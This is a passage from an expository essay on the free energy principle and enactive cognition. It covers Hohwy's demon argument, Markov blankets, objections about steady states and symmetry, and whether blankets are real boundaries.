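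An observer can answer some questions by acting. Hohwy borrows an example from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, in which an observer lives inside a cube with translucent walls. Five birds outside cast shadows on one wall, and mirrors cast a second set on another, so the observer sees ten moving shapes. If the observer could scare the birds and both sets of shadows scattered together, this would suggest a common cause. But the common cause could also be a demon that makes both sets scatter.

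Hohwy adds that the brain processes action inside the blanket, just as it processes perception. It learns which of its active states go with which sensory states, for instance that a certain command tends to precede the feeling of a raised arm. He argues that we can explain how it does this while ignoring what lies beyond the blanket. He calls this "throwing away the world", but only for the purpose of explaining the mind. He agrees that the world exists and causes our sensations.

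But action limits what the demon can do. When the agent tries to raise an arm, the demon has to supply the feeling of a rising arm, or the agent's prediction errors will grow. If the demon keeps refusing, the agent eventually dies. The demon therefore has to learn from the agent's output, just as the agent learns from its input. Hohwy compares the two to Huygens's clocks, whose oscillations are coupled. He sets aside a few unusual demons, such as one that happens to guess every sensation the agent expects.

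Because the demon has to respond to what the agent does, the agent can know something about the demon. Suppose the agent believes that its arm tends to go up when a friend is nearby, but less often when it is tired. If we remove the names "arm", "friend" and "tiredness", a pattern of relations between three things remains. If the agent keeps acting successfully on this pattern, something outside the agent must fit it. Hohwy concludes that, with or without a demon, the agent can know at least part of the causal and statistical structure of its world, but not the intrinsic nature of whatever has that structure, such as whether its arm is a real arm or part of the demon's machinery.

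The enactivist Evan Thompson and his co-author Diego Cosmelli had argued that scenarios like this undermine themselves, because keeping a brain in a vat alive and having normal experiences would require something very much like a body in an environment. Hohwy agrees that the demon would have to provide something that behaves like a body, but replies that the agent would still be unable to tell it from a real one.

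### What coupling can settle

Both sides therefore accept that an organism and its world are coupled across a boundary. They disagree about what this coupling implies about the organism's access to the world. Bruineberg, Kiverstein and Rietveld say the boundary is real but does not hide the causal structure of the environment from the organism. Hohwy thinks the organism remains epistemically isolated despite the coupling.

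Michael Kirchhoff and Kiverstein later replied to Hohwy in *The Markov Blanketed Mind*. They point out that a blanket separates inside from outside only where the two are coupled, and suggest that the boundary can extend beyond the body, for example around a spider and its web. Neither point answers Hohwy's demon argument, because his agent and demon are coupled too, and a spider whose blanket goes around its web still has to deal with flies from outside the blanket.

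A weakness of the demon argument is that it concerns whether beliefs are justified, not how perception works. A person who perceived the world directly, without inference, could also be unable to prove that no demon was at work. Clark makes the related point that scepticism is unlikely to go away even if the mind is embodied, so it is a poor test of embodiment. Hohwy reports this point with some sympathy.

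The example of the clocks suggests that a process does not become inference just by crossing a boundary, and that of the demon that coupling cannot make beliefs certain. An ecological-enactive theorist could admit that nobody can rule out the demon and still deny that seeing a friend involves an inference. Hohwy would then need some other reason to think that perception is inference, such as evidence about how the brain processes its input.

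### Thinking about what is absent

Such evidence might come from abilities that people have and clocks lack, such as planning next week's journey. A pendulum responds only to the beam's current movement. Seth and Clark suggest that dealing with absent or future things requires internal representations of them. If so, the clocks are a poor model of human minds, even if they model bacteria well.

Bruineberg and colleagues reply that states of action readiness reflect how an animal's surroundings are organised over time, so these states already reach beyond the present moment. They also suggest that people may reuse practical skills when they plan and imagine, and that people arrange their surroundings to support their thinking. They support the second point with an ethnographic study of architects at work, which Rietveld co-wrote. They say that how much the person and the surroundings each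 contribute is an open empirical question. They also leave open when, if ever, we need representations to explain an organism's internal structure.

This is a reasonable research programme, but it does not yet answer the objection. An architect can try out a change on a scale model and see the result, but someone lying awake in the dark, working out which train to catch, has no such help. They may be reusing skills learned from reading timetables, but using those skills without a timetable looks very much like representing one.

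Clark has suggested that grip is "the new representation". Bruineberg and colleagues reject this. They say that for Clark the generative model uses knowledge of the world to estimate the organism's current situation, whereas on their view it prepares the organism to act on several affordances at once and to switch quickly between them. The two views differ in emphasis, but the same state could both estimate the situation and prepare the organism to act. For example, a goalkeeper's brain might register where the ball is going by getting the body ready to dive there.

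### Maps and guides to action

Friston later supported part of the enactive view. In *A tale of two densities*, Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston (2019) argue that generative models guide action and are not structural representations. A structural representation works like a map, which helps people get around because its layout matches that of the place it represents. People can also consult a map when they are somewhere else, and they can make mistakes by relying on it. The philosopher Paweł Gładziejewski thinks that the brain's generative models are structural representations, and Hohwy has defended a similar view with Alex Kiefer.

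Ramstead and colleagues reply that this confuses two of the distributions in the free energy formula. Internal states encode only the variational density, which is the organism's best guess about what is causing its sensations. The organism realises the generative model through its adaptive behaviour rather than encoding it in the brain, and this model specifies what ought to happen to a creature of that kind. For example, a model of a hand movement has nothing in the world to copy until the organism moves its hand.

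Ramstead and colleagues concede more to Hohwy than their conclusion suggests. They grant that the variational density has properties similar to those of a structural representation, and they say that the organism has access only to its sensory states, not to the process that produces them. Hohwy could therefore give up the claim that the generative model is a map and still hold that there is an internal best guess about hidden causes, which is most of what the black box argument requires. Bruineberg, Kiverstein and Rietveld would have to show that this guess, too, is only a form of readiness.

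It is also hard to see how a model that no physical state encodes could guide anything. One response is that the model belongs to the scientist. *Living models or life modelled?* (van Es, 2020) takes this instrumentalist view of models in the free energy principle, and distinguishes the models scientists use to understand organisms from any that organisms use to find their way around. A meteorologist's equations can describe a storm accurately even though the storm does not use them. If generative models are like those equations, a successful model of an animal's behaviour does not show that the animal contains either a map of its world or a system of action readiness. Both claims would need evidence from the animal itself.

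## Whether the principle can describe living agents

Some enactivists doubt that the principle's mathematics fits animals at all, however one interprets the generative model. Bruineberg, Kiverstein and Rietveld had promised a "happier marriage" between the principle and enactive theory. Ezequiel Di Paolo, Evan Thompson and Randall Beer, who work on enactive theory, argue that the two do not fit together, while *The Problem of Meaning* (Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese, 2022) defends combining them. Di Paolo and colleagues prefer talk of action readiness to Helmholtz's talk of inference. But they think the main problem is what the principle assumes about living bodies and time, which the dispute over representation misses.

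### Self-production and sense-making

The enactive account of life starts from autopoiesis, the term biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela gave to the way living things produce themselves. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that makes the components that keep it going and marks itself off from its surroundings as a distinct unit. In a cell, for example, metabolism builds the membrane, and the membrane holds together the molecules that metabolism needs.

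Friston had described systems that keep their form behind a Markov blanket as autopoietic. Di Paolo and colleagues reply that persistence is not enough for autopoiesis. A crystal growing in a solution organises itself, holds its shape and lasts, but it does not keep rebuilding the processes that formed it.

Autopoiesis is not enough for agency either. An agent also needs adaptivity, the capacity to change course when it is heading towards the limits of what it can survive. Sense-making is what such a system does when it regulates its interactions with the world according to what is good or bad for it. Sugar, for instance, has value as food only in relation to organisms that can live on it, such as bacteria.

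### A steady state and a life history

In the form that Friston has developed since 2013, the principle assumes that an organism settles into a non-equilibrium steady state. Energy and matter keep flowing through a system in this condition, and its states keep changing, but the probability of finding it in any given state stays the same. If z stands for the states of the organism and its surroundings together, and p(z) for those fixed probabilities, the system's flow, leaving out random disturbances, is

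f(z) = (Q − Γ) ∇ℑ(z), where ℑ(z) = −ln p(z)

The gradient ∇ℑ points in the direction where surprisal rises most steeply. The term with Γ, which reflects the strength of the random disturbances, pushes the system the opposite way, towards more probable states. The term with Q adds a "solenoidal" flow, which circulates among equally probable states like a marble circling the inside of a bowl at a constant height. This equation explains why a lasting system can look as if it were reducing its surprisal, but it holds only if p stays fixed.

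Di Paolo and colleagues object that living things have histories, which change what is possible for them as well as what state they are in. An infant who learns to walk gains new ways to move, fall and reach things. A caterpillar that turns into a butterfly has wings to control. Adaptivity makes such changes routine because, on their definition, an animal in danger saves itself by altering the conditions that determine how its state will change. They conclude that a system that stays in one steady state cannot be adaptive in their sense, and that the free energy principle and enactive theory are incompatible on this point.

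They consider Clark's suggestion to treat an entire life cycle as one strategy for minimising free energy, so that metamorphosis would be a switch between phases of a single long steady state. They reply that this would make everything a person does statistically routine, including learning to drive for the first time. They also consider that an organism might pass through many short-lived steady states without any overall one. But then the principle would not describe the transitions, which enactive theorists most want to explain.

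A defender could also count the changing conditions as further states, so that learning to walk becomes a move within a larger state space. Even if someone could list all the new variables in advance, p(z) would still have to stay fixed, which is hard to assume over a whole life because a person goes through infancy only once. The assumption is much more reasonable for a healthy adult's body temperature over a week, so the objection does little to weaken the explanation of why people stay near 37 °C. It is a bigger problem where Bruineberg, Kiverstein and Rietveld want to explain more than survival, since skills like the footballer's depend on training that changes what a person can do.

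Di Paolo and colleagues also doubt that a Markov blanket captures how the world physically changes a body. Drinking water quenches thirst by changing the body, which is different from receiving information about water. Weightlessness makes an astronaut's body less dense without the body first receiving a signal to change. They treat this as a challenge rather than an incompatibility, because much depends on which processes count as internal.

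### Who regulates the coupling

Enactivists hold that a system coupled to its environment is an agent only if it sometimes alters that coupling itself, a condition they call interactional asymmetry. A bacterium that changes its swimming pattern when food runs low alters its coupling with its environment, while the sugar it feeds on does not.

This condition fits badly with the argument from Huygens's clocks, which relies on neither clock having a privileged role, so that neither is an agent on the enactive definition. Bruineberg, Kiverstein and Rietveld did not contradict themselves, because they limited the comparison to a minimal level, but it becomes less useful the more an animal regulates its own coupling. Hohwy could suggest that this regulation involves inference, since a bather who gets out before the water turns cold seems to anticipate something. To answer him, they would have to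 explain the regulation through skill and readiness alone.

Symmetry also matters to the mathematics. In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) tested the principle's conditions on some of the simplest systems that might meet them. Each state in these systems tends to return to a resting value, while random noise and weak, linear influences from other states disturb it. The states are external, sensory, active or internal, and external and internal states influence each other only through sensory and active ones.

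The principle requires the sensory and active states to form a Markov blanket. Aguilera and colleagues found that they rarely do so exactly, because their past values can leave traces on both the external and internal states that their present values do not reveal. When influences between states are weak, however, a blanket is a good approximation. For example, if there is one state of each kind and every permitted influence between them has an invented strength of 0.1, the formula from Aguilera and colleagues gives a leftover correlation of about 0.005 between the external and internal states.

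The requirement that solenoidal flows not link different kinds of state is harder to meet. When influences are weak and noise is equal, the solenoidal term Q depends on the difference between two states' influences on each other, so it vanishes only where those influences are equal. External states have no direct influence on active states in this set-up, so active states can have none on external states either. Actions could then affect the world only through sensory states. Similarly, sensory states could not directly influence internal ones. Systems that meet the requirement have symmetrical exchanges with their surroundings, whereas enactivists say an agent's exchanges are asymmetrical.

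Even for these systems, the principle's equations may reveal little about behaviour, because they describe an average over all the histories that could have led to the present blanket states. When Aguilera and colleagues simulated a symmetrical system, this average did not match how the most likely external state changed. In another example, with two variables, the system spiralled in towards a resting point while the average flow pointed away from it. Friston and colleagues have more recently said that the interpretation as inference holds only on average. Aguilera and colleagues compare this to saying that a population's actions maximise fitness on average, which is not enough to predict what one animal with its own past will do.

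These results cover only linear systems with weak influences. Brains are nonlinear, and Aguilera and colleagues expect stronger or nonlinear influences to make the conditions harder to meet, but they leave that to future work. They have shown that having senses and muscles between an animal and its world does not guarantee the conditions, though some brains may still meet them. Anyone who applies the principle to a particular animal therefore needs a further reason to think that the conditions hold there, at least approximately.

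### What each theory might add to the other

Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese think it is too early to call enactive theory and the free energy principle incompatible. Enactive theory needs a formal way to model autonomy and adaptivity, which the principle might provide. In return, enactive theory offers an answer to what they call the problem of meaning, which is how anything can matter to an agent from its own point of view. A statistical correlation between an organism and its surroundings does not make the surroundings matter to it. According to enactive theory, things matter to an organism because it has to keep itself going. Habits can 
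play a similar role. Smoking, for example, also has to be repeated to persist, and it gives the smoker reasons to care about cigarettes even though it harms the body.

Kiverstein and colleagues distinguish "mere" from "adaptive" active inference. One can describe synchronised clocks as inferring each other's states, but this is only a description, and neither clock can change its relation to the other. An adaptive system chooses between courses of action by their expected free energy. Their example is a simulated bacterium by Tschantz and colleagues, which either ran forward or tumbled into a new direction. It tumbled when it expected little benefit from running, learned what tumbling did, and ran again once there was less to gain from tumbling. Kiverstein and colleagues think this demonstrates a minimal kind of agency that the principle can model.

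Their reply to Di Paolo and colleagues starts from the same balance between exploring and exploiting. They argue that striking this balance requires metastable dynamics, in which a system moves between patterns of activity without settling permanently into any of them. Such a system can reorganise itself, and what it does next can depend on its past. But this answers only part of the objection, because a system can keep moving between its existing patterns without gaining a new one. The simulated bacterium can learn about running and tumbling, but it never acquires a third way to move. Kiverstein and colleagues acknowledge that, as far as they know, nobody has yet built the formal models their proposal needs.

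They reply to Aguilera and colleagues that a real system can violate the blanket condition for a while and still conform to it on average over longer periods. They suggest that these temporary violations leave room for memory and for an agent to regulate its coupling. This is a reasonable defence of the principle as an approximation. But if agents regulate their coupling while the condition fails, the principle describes them least well when they are exercising their agency. An accurate description of the long-run average could still leave that activity unexplained.

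*The Problem of Meaning* asks how to build artificial agents with needs, values and goals of their own. Kiverstein and colleagues conclude that minimising expected free energy could serve as such an agent's intrinsic norm, and that builders could start with self-sustaining habits instead of metabolism. The world would usually already matter to an agent with habits, but most existing models avoid the problem of relevance by fixing the options in advance. Kiverstein and colleagues leave open whether such an agent would have autonomy or only model it, since the simulated bacterium has no material body to maintain. They also report an objection from earlier work by Froese and Shigeru Taguchi that a simulated agent's existence does not depend on what it does, and that meaning cannot affect its behaviour in a fully deterministic world.

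### Whether blankets are real boundaries

Kiverstein's defence assumes that models based on the principle can be approximately true of organisms. Bruineberg has become more sceptical of drawing conclusions about organisms from such models. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two uses of the term "Markov blanket". A "Pearl blanket", named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is part of a statistical model and is used to identify which variables can be ignored. A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a real boundary between a system and its environment.

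They illustrate Pearl blankets with a burglar alarm. A burglar, a cat or a power surge can set it off, and a neighbour, John, may phone if he hears it. But John has tinnitus and sometimes phones when the alarm is silent. To predict whether he will phone, you need to know only whether the alarm is ringing and how bad his tinnitus is. These two variables form the blanket of John's call, but they are not a physical boundary around John. If you added the state of his phone battery to the model, the blanket would change even though nothing physical had changed.

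Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues think that Friston moved from one use of the blanket to the other in his simulation of a primordial soup. He found the blanket by tabulating which particles influenced each other electrochemically, leaving out the mechanical forces that also acted between them. He also stipulated what counted as the inside. A different threshold for counting a connection would have produced a very different table. They call it a "reification fallacy" to treat the resulting blanket as a property of the soup, like mistaking a feature of a map for a feature of the land.

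Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues do not rule out Friston blankets. They distinguish "inference with a model", which scientists do when they study a system, from "inference within a model", which the system itself would have to do. Claims about real boundaries belong to the second and need philosophical premises that the mathematics does not supply. The group criticises Hohwy for treating the blanket as the edge of what an agent can know, and also criticises work by Kirchhoff and Kiverstein. *The Emperor Is Naked* (2022), their reply to 35 commentaries, ends with a reflection on the "indiscriminate use" of both Markov blankets and the free energy principle.

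This gives Bruineberg a more direct answer to Hohwy than the clock argument did. That argument assumed the blanket was real, whereas Bruineberg can now ask Hohwy to show that it is. But defenders of the ecological-enactive reading face the same demand, and they cannot use a blanket in a model to show where an animal ends and its environment begins.

### Realism without literalism

Kiverstein and Kirchhoff answered with a commentary defending realism about Friston blankets "without literalism". Robertson, Kiverstein and Kirchhoff explain the term in a summary of their article *The Literalist Fallacy and the Free Energy Principle* (2025). Instrumentalists hold that the principle's models are useful fictions for making predictions. Robertson and colleagues say that many instrumentalists reach this view by assuming realists must think organisms literally embody the models' mathematical structure.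 But realists expect models to simplify and distort, and a model of a falling stone that ignores air resistance can still be right about gravity.

They support realism by citing models of eye movements and take the models' effectiveness as initial evidence that the models are at least partly true. This evidence supports those models more than the principle, since a model of how people scan a scene could be accurate even if the principle's claim about all living things were false.

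The charge of literalism does not fully answer Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues either. They object mainly that nobody has shown which parts of the model represent anything in the organism, and less that blankets fit organisms imperfectly. They compare blankets to contour lines, which appear on a map but not on the hillside. Contour lines still record real heights, so one compromise is that a blanket could record a real pattern of influence without being an object or a wall. Kiverstein would then have to show, for each organism, that the pattern exists and does not depend on the modeller's choice of variables.

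Two of the 2018 paper's authors therefore now disagree about how much the mathematics can establish. Kiverstein may also have moved closer to Hohwy. Robertson and colleagues summarise the principle as offering a solution to "an inference problem" that every organism, "from cells to humans", has to overcome, which is to work out the probable causes of its sensory observations. Bruineberg, Kiverstein and Rietveld had denied that organisms face such a problem in any sense that supports Helmholtz.

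The wording is a clear departure, but it is weak evidence of a change of mind because it comes from a short description for general readers, which puts "beliefs" in quotation marks and calls the inference problem a key assumption. In *The Problem of Meaning*, Kiverstein and colleagues attribute to Friston the view that inference just describes how an organism's internal dynamics flow. The larger difficulty is Kiverstein's realism. If models that describe organisms as inferring causes are approximately true, it is natural to conclude that organisms do something like inferring causes. To keep the 2018 position, Kiverstein would need to say that the models are right about the dynamics but that "inference" is part of the idealisation.

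Kirchhoff seems to take a view of this kind in his book *The Idealized Mind* (2025). According to Friston's *The Physics of 'As If'*, Kirchhoff concludes that we can attribute generative models and probabilistic inference to the brain only by idealising it. Friston partly disagrees. He says that "as if" in his own work expresses a mathematical equivalence, meaning that inference under a generative model exactly describes the activity of populations of neurons at a suitable scale. He compares this to an astronomer treating the moon as a sphere with only a position and a velocity. Someone landing there needs to know about the craters, but Friston says the astronomer's description "entails no approximation at the scale in question".

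The moon's exact shape and the tides slightly affect its orbit, so the moon is a less helpful example than it looks. Treating it as a sphere is an excellent approximation, which is closer to Kirchhoff's view than to Friston's. Even an exact equivalence would favour neither inference nor coupling, so it would not settle the dispute with Hohwy. Aguilera and colleagues' results also raise the question of whether the equivalence holds for a given brain at all, which depends on how that brain's states influence one another.
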